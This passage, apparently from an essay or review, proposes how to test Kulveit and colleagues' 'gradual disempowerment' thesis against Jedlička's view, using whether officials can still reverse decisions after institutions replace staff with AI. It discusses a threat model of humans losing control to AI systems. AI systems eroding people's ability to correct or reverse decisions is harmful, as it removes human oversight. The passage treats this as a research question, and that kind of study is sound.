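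A fair test would require researchers on both sides to say in advance what results they expected. Kulveit and colleagues' argument implies that officials' ability to reverse decisions should fall most in institutions that replace most of their staff with AI. Jedlička's implies that the results should differ sharply between countries, and that some should recover after people organise against AI. If officials could still reverse decisions as easily after ten years in offices that had replaced nearly all their staff, that would be evidence against gradual disempowerment. A steady fall in this ability across countries with very different politics, while people there reported being satisfied, would support Kulveit and colleagues' concern.
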